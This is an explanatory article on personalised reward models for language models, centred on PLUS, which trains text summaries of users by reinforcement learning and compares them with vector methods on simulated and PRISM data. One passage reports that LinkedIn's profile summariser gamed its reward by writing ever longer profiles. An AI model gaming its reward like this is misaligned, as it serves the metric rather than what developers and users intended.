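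PAL, an earlier method of this kind, first appeared in 2024. In one version, answers and users are points in the same space, and a user prefers the answer closer to their ideal point. That point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. An ideal point suits preferences for a particular amount of something. For example, a person may want a summary of 100 words and dislike both 20 and 500. A reward that always favours shorter text instead leads to the empty summaries that P-RLHF produced. PAL's other version lets the user's ideal depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of LoRe's weighted sum.

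With ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted about 92% of those users' other choices on the Reddit length data, compared with 55% for P-RLHF. The comparison favours PAL, partly because P-RLHF has no step for learning from new users' choices and so could not use the ten examples. The simulated population also contained only two types of user, which suits a model with two prototypes. For a user who has made no choices yet, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the known users' weights.

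A similar method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) infers a user's weights from ten responses. Human evaluators preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

When Bose and colleagues gave each method more examples from new users, LoRe improved steadily, but VPL and PAL hardly changed. Some of LoRe's advantage depends on the data. In one test it reached 93.3% accuracy on new users, against 86.4% for a single reward model, but the researchers had simulated each user as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. With real people, its lead over a single model for new users ranged from about two percentage points on Reddit summaries to ten on PRISM.

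Sharing components also limits which users the model can represent. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the example above, A beats B by 1 on the first component and loses by 2 on the second, so no set of weights can give A more than a 73% chance of being chosen, even for a user who always chooses it. If every component favoured A, the model could not predict that any user prefers B. Adding components lets the model represent more kinds of users, but each user then has to supply more choices.

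### Learning where to start

With so few choices per person, the result depends heavily on the starting weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which learns these starting weights. MRM uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task, and treats each user as a task.

MRM represents a user by weights on shared components, much as LoRe does, and splits each training user's choices into two sets. An inner loop begins at starting weights shared by all users and takes a few gradient steps on the first set. An outer loop then measures the adapted weights' prediction error on the second set, and changes the starting weights and the components to reduce that error across users. Training therefore optimises the starting weights to work well after a little adaptation, and these may differ from the weights that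 work best without any.

In the example, the model starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and gives A a 38% chance. If the user chooses A, a single gradient step of size 0.5 moves the weights to about (0.81, −0.12) and raises the predicted chance of A to 74%. The weights can take these values because MRM does not force them to stay positive or add up to 1. Such a large change is useful if the choice reflected a lasting preference but harmful if it was a slip, so the starting weights and the step size both matter.

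Cai and colleagues also change the outer loop's objective. An average over users would favour common preferences, so they give more weight to the users whose choices the adapted model predicts worst. This may protect people with unusual tastes, but it could also give extra influence to careless raters, whose choices are hard to predict too. MRM outperformed earlier methods in their tests, including on people whose data were not in the training set.

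### Giving the reward model the whole history

All these methods compress information about the user. The full-history baseline instead places the user's past choices, as text, before the new prompt and trains the reward model to use them. Nam and colleagues call this in-context learning (ICL). It discards nothing, needs no encoder, and works for new users as soon as they have a history, so it is a natural test of whether compression is worthwhile.

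One drawback is that the history can be long. If it contains eight pairs of 300-word answers, the reward model has to process 4,800 words of old answers before it reaches the new one. Reinforcement learning scores a very large number of answers, and the system repeats this work for each one unless it stores the intermediate results.

A full history can also distract the reward model. Suppose a user has always chosen the gentler answer, but all their past questions were about cooking, and now they ask about a tax bill. Their preference for gentleness still applies, but most of the history is about recipes. The reward model has to learn which parts to ignore, only from whether its predictions were right. Nam and colleagues argue that so much input makes this harder to learn, and in their experiments the full-history model did worst when the topic changed.

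### Text or numbers?

A user summary also compresses the user's history, but a language model can write and read it using skills it already has. The reward model can interpret the phrase "prefers gentle replies" before personalised training starts, whereas it has to learn what a vector means entirely from the preference data. A summariser can also work from ordinary, unrated conversations, while VPL's encoder needs pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

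A summary can also be used with other models. Nam and colleagues gave their summaries to GPT-4o, which they had not trained, to personalise its answers. A VPL vector would not work there, because only the reward model trained with it can use it. Users can also read and correct their own summaries, although this helps only if the text reflects what the system uses.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much information a vector loses. Nam and colleagues cite earlier work in which squeezing text into a single vector hurt performance. Poddar and colleagues knew of the same work, but reported that VPL could compress a user's preferences without making the reward model worse. Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques co-wrote both papers. The later evidence of collapse supports the more cautious view of VPL, but Kim and Kim's repair suggests that the problem came partly from the training method rather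 than from vectors themselves.

Vectors also have advantages. LoRe stores a short list of weights for each person, and combining these with an answer's component scores takes almost no computation, while a summary adds text that the reward model must process. VPL's distribution also directly measures uncertainty, which helps in choosing the next question. Vectors can be just as accurate when preferences are simple. For example, VPL made no errors in Poddar and colleagues' test with two types of user who disagreed about pets.

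Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. On PRISM, Li and colleagues gave two models the users' backgrounds and stated preferences as text. One model also had learned user vectors, and its answers won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with the other's. This is only weak evidence that the text left something out, because there were just 76 comparisons, GPT-4o judged them while playing the part of each user, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 test users were also new, so the model had no individual vector for them. Users' descriptions of themselves also differ from summaries that a model has learned to write to predict their choices.

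The clearest advantage of a vector over a summary is that it is easier to train. Developers can calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the prediction loss, and use these gradients to adjust the encoder that produced the vector. The words in a summary cannot change by tiny amounts, so PLUS trains its summariser by reinforcement learning, rewarding each finished summary according to how well the reward model predicts the user's choice with it. This reward is a single number for the whole summary, so it does not directly show which sentences helped.

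## How does a model learn to write useful summaries of users?

To train a summariser, developers need a way to tell good summaries from bad ones. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) used people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries of users are harder to judge, because a rater could check one against the user's past conversations but would struggle to tell which details matter for that user's future choices. In PLUS, Nam and colleagues therefore count a summary as good if it helps the reward model predict which answer the user chose, and they set no standard for the text itself.

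The summariser and the reward model share one loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)), with z drawn from the summariser's output for this user context

averaged over users, their choices and the summaries that the summariser might write. Apart from z, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It depends on the reward model's weights, which determine the scores, and on the summariser's weights, which determine z. PLUS trains the two models jointly by updating them in turn, with one held fixed while the other changes. Nam and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

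### Why the summariser needs reinforcement learning

The reward model can learn by ordinary gradient descent because the summary is a fixed part of its input, but the summariser can't because its output is text. The summariser writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random. A tiny change in its weights might raise the probability of "cats" from 10% to 10.1%, but the summary nearly always stays the same, and so does the loss. The gradient through the drawn text is therefore zero, so it doesn't show how to change the weights to improve the summary.

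Reinforcement learning works instead with the average reward over all the summaries that the summariser might write. This average does change smoothly, because each summary counts in proportion to its probability. Its gradient is

average of [reward(z) × gradient of log π(z)]

where π(z) is the probability that the summariser writes z for this user. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient, so the program never has to differentiate through the text. It writes complete summaries, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The estimate is noisy, because each batch contains only a small sample of the possible summaries.

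### One round of training

Each round of the PLUS algorithm has five steps:

1. The system samples a batch of examples, usually 256. Each contains a user context, a new prompt with two answers, and the user's choice between them.
2. The summariser writes a summary from each user context.
3. The reward model scores both answers with the summary as part of its input. The summary's reward is log sigmoid(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)), which is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice.
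4. The system updates the summariser by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make high-reward summaries more likely.
5. The system updates the reward model on the same summaries and choices, using the loss above.

Suppose a user has repeatedly chosen facts about cats over facts about dogs. The new pair also has one answer about each animal, and the user again chooses the one about cats. The table shows the rewards for three possible summaries, with invented score gaps.

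| Summary | Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the actual choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wants information about cats" | 2.0 | 88% | −0.13 |
| "Enjoys friendly, playful pets" | 0.1 | 52% | −0.64 |
| "Wants information about dogs" | −2.0 | 12% | −2.13 |

The reward is always negative, and is close to zero when the reward model is confident and correct. If the reward model gave each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the reward would be −0.69, so the vague summary is barely better than no information. PPO makes the summary about cats more likely and the other two less likely.

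A specific summary that is wrong gets a much lower reward than a vague one. With these numbers, naming an animal earns more reward on average than giving no information only if the summariser names the right one more than about 72% of the time. The reward therefore encourages the summariser to make specific claims only where the user context supports them.

At first, all three gaps are likely to be small, because a new reward model has not yet learned to connect the word "cats" in a summary with answers about cats. In the fifth step, it learns to widen the gap when a summary mentions cats, because those users usually chose the answer about cats. The vague summary occurs with cat lovers and dog lovers alike, so the reward model cannot learn from it which animal to favour. In the next round, specific summaries receive higher rewards than before, which trains the summariser more strongly to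 write them. This feedback can also make joint training unstable, because each model learns from a target that keeps changing. Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because it had performed well in other settings where rewards change during training.

### How PPO assigns credit to words

The reward arrives only when the summary is complete, and every token before the last has a reward of zero. PPO needs a separate number for each token, called its advantage, which estimates how much that token helped. To calculate it, PPO trains a critic, another network that estimates from an unfinished summary what reward the finished one will get. With the settings that Nam and colleagues used, the advantage of token t is

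δ(t) + 0.95 × δ(t+1) + 0.95² × δ(t+2) + …

where δ(t) is the change in the critic's estimate when token t appears. For the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the critic's previous estimate.

Suppose the critic's estimate stays at −0.40 until the word "cats" appears, then rises to −0.13, which is also the final reward. "Cats" gets an advantage of 0.27. The token just before it gets 0.95 × 0.27, or 0.26, and a token ten places earlier gets 0.16. Earlier tokens share the credit because they led up to the useful word. The accuracy of these advantages depends on the critic, which has to learn its estimates from rewards for whole summaries. PPO then rescales the advantages across the batch so that they average zero.

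PPO also limits how far it follows each batch. The advantages describe summaries that the summariser wrote before the update, so they become less reliable as its probabilities change. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ζ × advantage, clip(ζ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where ζ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If "cats" had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but going further brings no extra benefit. For a token with a negative advantage, the benefit stops at 8%.

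Small changes can add up over many rounds. Ten increases of 20% would take the probability of "cats" from 10% to 62%. PLUS therefore adds a KL penalty, as ordinary RLHF does, which discourages the summariser from moving far from the language model it started as. Suppose training has made each of the 50 tokens in a summary 1.5 times as likely as it was originally. The logarithms of these ratios add up to about 20. Multiplying by a coefficient of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.2, which is noticeable beside the difference of about 0.5 between the specific and vague summaries. A coefficient of 0.001 would reduce the penalty to 0.02, which is too small to have much effect.

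Nam and colleagues started with one of these two coefficients and found that the smaller one worked better on two of their datasets. A smaller coefficient weakens the penalty, which leaves the summariser freer to find whatever wording helps prediction. But the reward contains no term for accuracy or readability, and a weaker penalty does less to keep the text close to ordinary descriptions of people.

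### What each model receives

The summariser receives the user context and an instruction, but not the new prompt, the two answers or the choice that will determine its reward. It therefore cannot earn a reward by hinting at the chosen answer, and has to describe the user in a way that helps with prompts it has not seen. Developers can also generate a summary once and reuse it for every later prompt.

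The reward model receives the summary, the prompt and an answer, but not the user context, so it can't use any detail from that context that the summariser leaves out. The summary appears in the user's own message, introduced as a description of "my preferences based on previous conversations".

This arrangement makes the rewards noisier. A good description of a user's taste in tone may receive a low reward if the new pair of answers differs mainly in factual detail, while an uninformative summary receives a high reward when nearly everyone prefers the same answer. This noise averages out only over many examples. Every training example also needs a recorded choice between two answers, even when the user context consists of ordinary conversations without ratings.

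Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on three kinds of data. Pets is an artificial dataset of users who prefer to talk about either cats or dogs. UltraFeedback contains chatbot answers rated on several qualities, which allowed researchers to simulate users with different priorities. PRISM contains real people's conversations. The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Summariser | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters |
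| Reward model | 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, from the same family as the summariser |
| Past examples per user | 3 for Pets and PRISM, 2 to 4 for UltraFeedback |
| Length limit in the prompt | 50 words for Pets and UltraFeedback, 100 for PRISM |
| Training examples | 1,970 for Pets, 10,000 or 40,000 for UltraFeedback, 20,000 for PRISM |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 for the summariser, 0.000009 for the reward model |
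| Hardware | 2 to 4 Nvidia H200 processors |

The models are small, and there is little information about each person. With three past examples, a summary can describe only what those three choices reveal. The summariser also changes in much smaller steps than the reward model that scores it, because its learning rate is 18 times lower.

The summariser's instructions influence its summaries before any training. For UltraFeedback and PRISM, the prompt contains the past questions with the chosen and rejected answers, and instructions to write a short summary that would guide future replies without dwelling on the topics of particular conversations. This makes sense if people who like detail or caution on one subject also like it on others. The PRISM prompt also includes a hint that preferences often differ in verbosity, diversity and fluency. The Pets prompt has no warning about topics, because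 the preferences in that dataset are about the topic itself. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with a summariser that developers have already told roughly what to look for, and they would have to make that judgement again for a new dataset.

The Pets summaries show how training improves on prompting alone. Before training, the summariser usually identified the animal. When it failed, it gave a reasonable reading of the three examples that didn't help to predict the user's next choice. One summary said that the user wanted short, factual information and disliked anecdotes. Another mentioned affectionate and playful qualities, which could apply to either animal. After training, a typical summary said that the user wanted information about cats and not about dogs. It also excluded "human effects", a phrase with no obvious meaning. Stray words like these can survive training because they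 incur little penalty if the reward model still predicts the right choice.

### Other ways to reward a summary

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to write text profiles for recommender systems. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning et al., 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that first appeared in 2024, before PLUS. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system built for job seekers on LinkedIn. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai et al., May 2026) introduces BLUE, which adds a reward based on vectors. All three share the premise that a good summary helps predict what the user does next, but they use different predictors.

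| System | What the summary has to help predict | What makes the prediction | Does the predictor change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS | Choice between two answers | Reward model | Yes |
| RLPF | Next film, book or place | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No |
| LinkedIn's system | Job applications | A larger language model | No |
| BLUE | Next product or place | An embedding model and the summariser itself | Only the summariser |

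In RLPF, the summariser writes a summary of a user from a list of 50 items and the user's ratings. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model that stays frozen, then uses the summary to pick the user's next item from four options. The summariser receives a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if wrong. Wu and colleagues used multiple choice because a model asked to name the next film without options would almost never succeed, so the summariser would rarely receive a positive reward.

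A frozen predictor gives the summariser a stable target and cannot adapt to any odd wording in the summaries. PLUS could not freeze its reward model at the start, because a new reward model's scores mean little until it has learned from people's choices. Freezing works in RLPF because Gemini could already make sensible guesses from a description.

RLPF also subtracts 0.003 from the reward for every token above a target length, so a summary 100 tokens too long loses 0.3, as much as if the chance of a correct pick had fallen by 30 percentage points. Being shorter than the target adds almost nothing to the reward. Like PLUS, RLPF uses a KL penalty, partly to preserve the model's original ability to summarise.

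Training raised the share of correct picks from 61% to 72% for films, from 66% to 71% for books and from 48% to 56% for local businesses. The summaries averaged 200 tokens, against 748 for the full histories. Predictions from the summaries were better than those from the full histories for books and businesses, and slightly worse for films. PaLM 2, which played no part in training, also predicted better with the trained summaries (67% against 58% for films), so the gain was not limited to Gemini.

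However, a summary that helps with one prediction may not help with another. Wu and colleagues also trained summarisers to help predict a user's favourite film genre. Their summaries were about 25% better than untrained ones for that task, but 7% worse for predicting the next film. Training on the next film improved both predictions. The choice of prediction task therefore affects what a summary contains. PLUS trains its summariser on choices between answers, which its reward model has to predict, but this doesn't guarantee that the summaries will be useful for anything else.

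Arora and colleagues compared two kinds of reward for predicting whether someone would apply for a job. One gives credit only for a right answer, as RLPF does, and the other also depends on the predictor's confidence. In the cat example, a right-or-wrong reward would be the same for the specific and vague summaries, because both lead the reward model to score the chosen answer higher. PLUS can distinguish them because its reward uses the probability.

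LinkedIn's confidence reward is roughly the gap, limited to between −4 and 6, while PLUS's reward levels off as the gap grows. Widening a correct gap from 2 to 6 adds 4 points to LinkedIn's reward but only 0.12 to PLUS's. PLUS therefore rewards the summariser little for making a correct prediction even more confident, and more for fixing summaries that lead to wrong predictions.

The LinkedIn summariser also learned to exploit its reward by writing longer and longer profiles, which were more likely to contain something that would influence the predictor. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed this growth but did not stop it, while a length penalty kept profiles at about 150 tokens. PLUS has no length term in its reward and relies on the word limits in its prompts.

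BLUE moves the main test from text to vectors. A frozen embedding model, which turns text into a vector, processes the profile and the descriptions of the items. The profile earns more when its vector is close to that of the user's next item and far from those of other items. One part of this reward is

log [e^(s(next item)/τ) / sum of e^(s(item)/τ) over the next item and the alternatives]

where s is the similarity between the profile's vector and an item's, and τ sets how sharply the reward responds to differences. With a single alternative, this is the logarithm of a sigmoid of the difference in similarity, the same form as PLUS's reward. BLUE compares the right item with many alternatives at once, so each example tests the profile more thoroughly. It also applies the test in the other direction, by checking whether the item is closer to this user's profile than to other users' profiles.

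A second reward keeps the profile useful as text. The summariser reads its own profile and tries to pick the next item from a list. Tan and colleagues tested each reward by removing it. When they trained with both rewards on clothing purchases and tested on books, a search through 100 candidates placed the right book in the top ten 52% of the time. Without the vector reward, this fell to 41%. Without the text reward, it stayed at 52%, but the accuracy of a language model that used the profile and recent purchases to pick the next book fell from 67% to 63%.

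BLUE also replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The summariser writes several profiles for the same user, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group average. All the profiles are scored on the same pair of answers, so an easy pair raises every reward equally and the comparison cancels the increase. PLUS's critic cannot correct for an easy pair because it estimates the reward from the text alone, without the answers.

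BLUE's results also show that a trained profile preserves some information much better than other information. For books, a language model picked the next item correctly 58% of the time when it read only the profile, and 59% when it read the whole history. But when predicting the user's star ratings, its average error was 1.54 stars with the profile and 0.86 with the history. The history included star ratings, but neither of BLUE's rewards depended on predicting them.

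## How much does accuracy improve on test users built to disagree?

PLUS rewards a summary for helping to predict a choice, so the most direct test is how well PLUS predicts choices outside its training data. Most of these tests use simulated users. Poddar and colleagues built the first versions this way because public datasets of people with clearly conflicting preferences were scarce. Researchers also know what each simulated user prefers, so they can compare PLUS with an oracle, a reward model given those preferences directly.

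### How the tests work

In Poddar and colleagues' version of Pets, two types of user rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. Both types have the same favourite and least favourite, but they disagree about the order of the middle two. Nam and colleagues use a simpler version, in which half the users prefer cats and half prefer dogs. The system predicts a user's next choice from three past choices. There are 194 test pairs.

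UltraFeedback-P2 uses answers that already have separate scores for different qualities. One type of user always chooses the more helpful answer, and the other always chooses the more honest one. Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and B scores 4 and 5. The first type chooses A and the second chooses B. The researchers removed pairs in which one answer scored higher on both qualities, because those pairs don't help tell the two types apart.

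UltraFeedback-P4 adds truthfulness and instruction-following. Poddar and colleagues created four types of user from the four qualities, while Nam and colleagues describe users who value some subset of them. Here too the researchers removed pairs on which everyone agrees, but some types can still agree on the remaining pairs. P2 and P4 each have 2,000 test pairs.

Removing the pairs that users agree on makes personalisation look more valuable than it would be on ordinary requests. Poddar and colleagues measured this effect on Pets, using GPT-2. On disputed pairs alone, a single reward model got 63.3% right and VPL, their vector method, got 100%. When they included the pairs on which both types of user agreed, the single model rose to 94.9%, and VPL's lead shrank from 37 percentage points to 5.

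### Results with a small reward model

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. The ± figures are 95% intervals from three training runs. The untrained summariser is the language model that PLUS starts from, and it stays fixed while the reward model learns to use its summaries.

| Method | Pets | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
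| Single reward model | 44.2 ± 7.0 | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 53.5 ± 3.3 |
| DPL | 46.2 ± 11.0 | 58.5 ± 1.7 | 55.2 ± 3.7 |
| VPL | 100 ± 0 | 58.4 ± 0.9 | 54.2 ± 5.8 |
| Full history | 100 ± 0 | 59.6 ± 1.8 | 57.2 ± 1.0 |
| Untrained summariser | 96.2 ± 4.1 | 59.9 ± 0.5 | 56.9 ± 1.1 |
| PLUS | 99.8 ± 0.9 | 69.4 ± 2.8 | 62.1 ± 0.7 |
| Oracle | 100 ± 0 | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.9 |

Pets is too easy a test to distinguish the personalised methods from one another. Even the untrained summariser makes only about seven mistakes in 194 pairs, and VPL and the full-history model make none. The test mainly confirms that information about the user reaches the reward model.

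On P2, PLUS gains 11.3 points over the single model and 9.5 over the untrained summariser. On P4, the gains are 8.6 and 5.2 points. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Training probably matters more here than on Pets, where the untrained summariser usually mentions the animal anyway. Here, its summary of three unrelated chatbot conversations could cover tone, length, structure or detail, which might not distinguish a user who values honesty from one who values helpfulness.

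The single model's 58% on P2 may mean that one type of user made more of the choices than the other. Poddar and colleagues report this kind of imbalance in their own datasets.

VPL does no better than the single model on P2. A collapsed encoder would explain this, and VPL's encoder did collapse in Kim and Kim's experiments. Nam and colleagues suspect that the fixed-length vector itself is the cause. Poddar and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy for VPL on their own P2 data, with 74.8% using GPT-2 and 76.4% using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On P4 they reported 61.5%, almost the same as PLUS.

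These numbers aren't directly comparable with the table. Poddar and colleagues drew each user's past choices from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 for Llama, much like a questionnaire. Their encoder was therefore given the same pairs repeatedly, while the histories in Nam and colleagues' tests vary between training and testing. The single model also scored only 49.8% on Poddar and colleagues' P2, so the balance of the data probably differed too. Together, the results suggest that PLUS works much better than VPL with varied histories. A developer who can ask every user the same few questions has less reason to avoid vectors.

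### Why PLUS can match the oracle on P2

PLUS infers a user's type from two to four choices, but on P2 it is as accurate as an oracle that is told the type. A rough calculation suggests that this is not because the summaries capture nearly everything that matters.

Let a be the chance that the reward model ranks a test pair correctly when it has the right type, and q the chance that the summary conveys the right type. The two types disagree on every pair, so a wrong type reverses the correct ranking:

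accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

With the oracle's a = 0.69, PLUS could reach 69% accuracy only if q were almost exactly 1. At q = 0.9, accuracy would fall to 65%.

But working out a user's type from a past choice takes the same skill as predicting a new one, because both require recognising which answer was more helpful and which was more honest. If the system gets this right 69% of the time and takes a majority vote over three past choices, it identifies the type 77% of the time. Accuracy on the new pair is then 0.77 × 0.69 + 0.23 × 0.31, or about 60%, close to the results for the full-history model and the untrained summariser. To reach 69% on the new pair, the system would need to judge each pair correctly about 77% of the time.

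The calculation assumes that every past choice is equally informative and that mistakes are independent. A good summariser could do better by relying on the clearest examples. Still, the PLUS reward model probably learned to judge helpfulness and honesty better than the oracle did. Nam and colleagues found that training their UltraFeedback oracles for more than one pass through the data made them more accurate. A reward model can therefore score higher than the oracle, and matching the oracle's score doesn't show that the summaries are complete.

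On P4 the oracle is well ahead of PLUS, which closes only half the gap between the single model and the oracle. One reason may be that P4 had four times as much training data, which gives an oracle more chance to learn each quality. Another may be that the users are harder to identify. If there are four types of user and they split two against two on a past pair, the user's choice rules out two types, so it takes at least two such choices to find the right one. If they split three against one and the user sides with the three, the choice rules out only one type. Some histories of two to four choices will therefore not contain enough information to identify the user's type, however good the summariser is.

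Larger reward models gave similar results. Nam and colleagues repeated the tests once each with Qwen and Llama reward models of 3 billion parameters. On P4, the oracle rose to 73.1% with Qwen and 73.8% with Llama, but PLUS reached only 62.5% and 62.8%. The larger models improved PLUS only a little when given the same short histories, so its accuracy on P4 is probably limited by the information about the user. On P2, PLUS scored 69.9% with Qwen and 66.9% with Llama, again close to the oracles.

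### Different histories and larger competitors

Assistants usually give one answer at a time, so most user histories contain no rejected answers. Nam and colleagues tested this case by showing the system only the answers a user chose, presented as past conversations. In another test, they kept both the chosen and rejected answers and added a hint that users typically care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The hint was the same for every user, so it didn't reveal any one user's type, and a designer might be able to supply it without knowing what each user wants.

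| What the system receives | Full history, P2 | PLUS, P2 | Full history, P4 | PLUS, P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answers | 59.6 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| Chosen and rejected answers, with the hint | 59.7 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Chosen answers only | 58.6 | 68.3 | 57.0 | 62.5 |

PLUS beats the full-history model by 4.5 to 10.6 points in every case. The hint raises PLUS's accuracy by a little under one point on both datasets. Leaving out the rejected answers lowers accuracy by about one point on P2 and raises it slightly on P4. With 2,000 test pairs, chance alone can move a single accuracy figure by about two points, so the changes from the hint and the rejected answers are too small to mean much.

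The result with only chosen answers is encouraging, but the test is easier than real use because every answer in the history is one the user preferred to an alternative. An ordinary chat log also includes answers that the user disliked but had no chance to reject. The system would have to infer that dislike from complaints, follow-up questions or silence.

PLUS is also larger than the full-history model in the first table, which has only the small reward model and no summariser, so Nam and colleagues trained larger full-history models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 61.4% on P2 and 58.6% on P4, and a Qwen model with 7 billion reached 61.8% and 58.8%. Both scored below every version of PLUS, by at least five points on P2 and three on P4, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

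A full-history model might still catch up with PLUS, given more data or better training. The history contains everything that the summariser reads, so the weaker model has the information but doesn't use it as well. Nam and colleagues report trying several learning rates and batch sizes for the single model, DPL, VPL and the oracle, but they don't mention doing so for the full-history model. Longer training improved the oracles, so it would be useful to know whether it also improves the full-history model, the strongest simple alternative to PLUS.

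### Trained on cats and dogs, tested on birds and rabbits

For Pets-OOD (out of distribution), Nam and colleagues trained each system on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested it on users who preferred birds or rabbits. Both the past choices and the new answers were about birds and rabbits, so a system that had learned only to sort people into cat lovers and dog lovers would fail.

| Method | Accuracy on Pets-OOD (%) |
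|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.5 ± 6.5 |
| DPL | 49.0 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 44.8 ± 10.0 |
| Full history | 72.5 ± 7.8 |
| Untrained summariser | 85.8 ± 10.0 |
| PLUS | 93.7 ± 10.0 |
| Oracle | 100 ± 0 |

VPL falls from a perfect score on the original animals to roughly chance on new ones, presumably because the reward model could not learn from its training data what a vector for a bird lover means. The oracle, which receives the preference in words, gets everything right, evidently because it learned to match any animal in the description with the same animal in the answer.

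An untrained summariser accounts for 13.3 points of PLUS's 21.2-point lead over the full-history model, so much of the advantage doesn't come from training the summariser. Nam and colleagues take PLUS's score as evidence that it has learned a general way of extracting information about users, but an ordinary language model can already describe a preference, such as liking birds, without training on users who share it.

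Training the summariser adds another 7.8 points, but with only three runs this gain is uncertain. The caption describes the ± figures as both 95% intervals and standard deviations. If they are 95% intervals, a rough interval for the gain is −1 to 17 points, and it would be wider if they are standard deviations. PLUS was the only method apart from the oracle to average above 90%, but its interval extends down to 84%, below the untrained summariser's average. More runs on the 200 test pairs would be an easy way to reduce this uncertainty.

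### Checking the headline percentages

In the abstract of the published paper, Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves accuracy by 11–77% over a single reward model and, with new users and topics, by 25% over the best personalised method. These percentages can mean either percentage points or relative changes, so they need to be checked against the tables.

The 11% is a relative change. On P4, with the larger Qwen reward model, accuracy rose from 56.25% to 62.45%, a gain of 6.2 points, or 11% of the starting figure. The paper ties the 77% to Pets, where accuracy rose from 44.15% to 99.8%. That is a gain of 55.7 points, or 126% in relative terms, so the 77% doesn't match the tables as either a point gain or a relative one. A relative gain of 77% would require the single model to have scored about 56%.

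The 25% doesn't match either. On Pets-OOD, PLUS beats the full-history model by 21.2 points, or 29%. Its relative gain is 109% over VPL and 9% over the untrained summariser. Some of the headline figures may come from earlier runs. The tables are a better guide, and percentage points are more reliable than relative gains, which depend heavily on the baseline. For example, the single model scored 44% on Pets, and its margin of error includes the 50% that guessing would give. If it had scored exactly 50%, the same PLUS result would have been a relative gain of about 100% instead of 126%.

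### What counts as a new user

The "new users" in these tests are new only in a limited sense. Each simulated user is a preference type plus a few choices. On P2 and P4, the test users have choice histories that weren't in the training data, but they have the same preference types as the training users. On Pets-OOD, the content is new, but the preferences take the same form as in training. Every user still prefers one animal to another, and their past choices involve the same two animals as the next choice.

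None of these tests covers a person who cares about a quality that played no part in training. If a system is trained on helpfulness and honesty, its summaries might omit that a user mainly wants short answers, because the summariser was never rewarded for mentioning length. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. People in PRISM whose data were not in the training set are therefore a much harder test than any of these simulated users.

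## Do the gains hold for real people the system has not met?

On PRISM, the dataset of real people's conversations, PLUS predicted known users' choices slightly better than a single reward model did, but new users' choices slightly worse. Nam and colleagues also report that PLUS summaries helped GPT-4o personalise its answers to new users, though a reward model judged those answers rather than the users. In the largest experiment where people judged personalised assistants themselves, most of the improvement came from training on everybody's preferences together.

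### What PRISM contains

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 and published it in 2024. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same people, describes the original procedure. Each of the 1,500 participants filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject, some about their values and some about a controversial subject.

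In the first turn, up to four language models answered the participant's message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then gave two answers at each later turn, and the participant rated both. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person.

Choices in PRISM are hard to predict. Participants picked their own topics, so few of them judged answers to the same question. In later turns, both answers came from the same model and may have differed very little. The models also had instructions to stay under 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings, which removed one of the easiest preferences to learn.

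### PLUS on known and new users

Nam and colleagues kept only participants who had completed the survey and all six conversations. They trained on 20,000 pairs from 1,000 people, about 20 pairs each. To test known users, they trained the system on five of each person's conversations and had it predict choices in the remaining one. They also tested the system on 308 new users. For each test, the summariser read three past examples from the user, and a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters scored the answers.

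The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The last row shows results for a reward model that received the user's survey answers about which qualities mattered to them.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DPL | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Full history | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summariser | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
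| User's survey answers | 62.6 | 62.3 |

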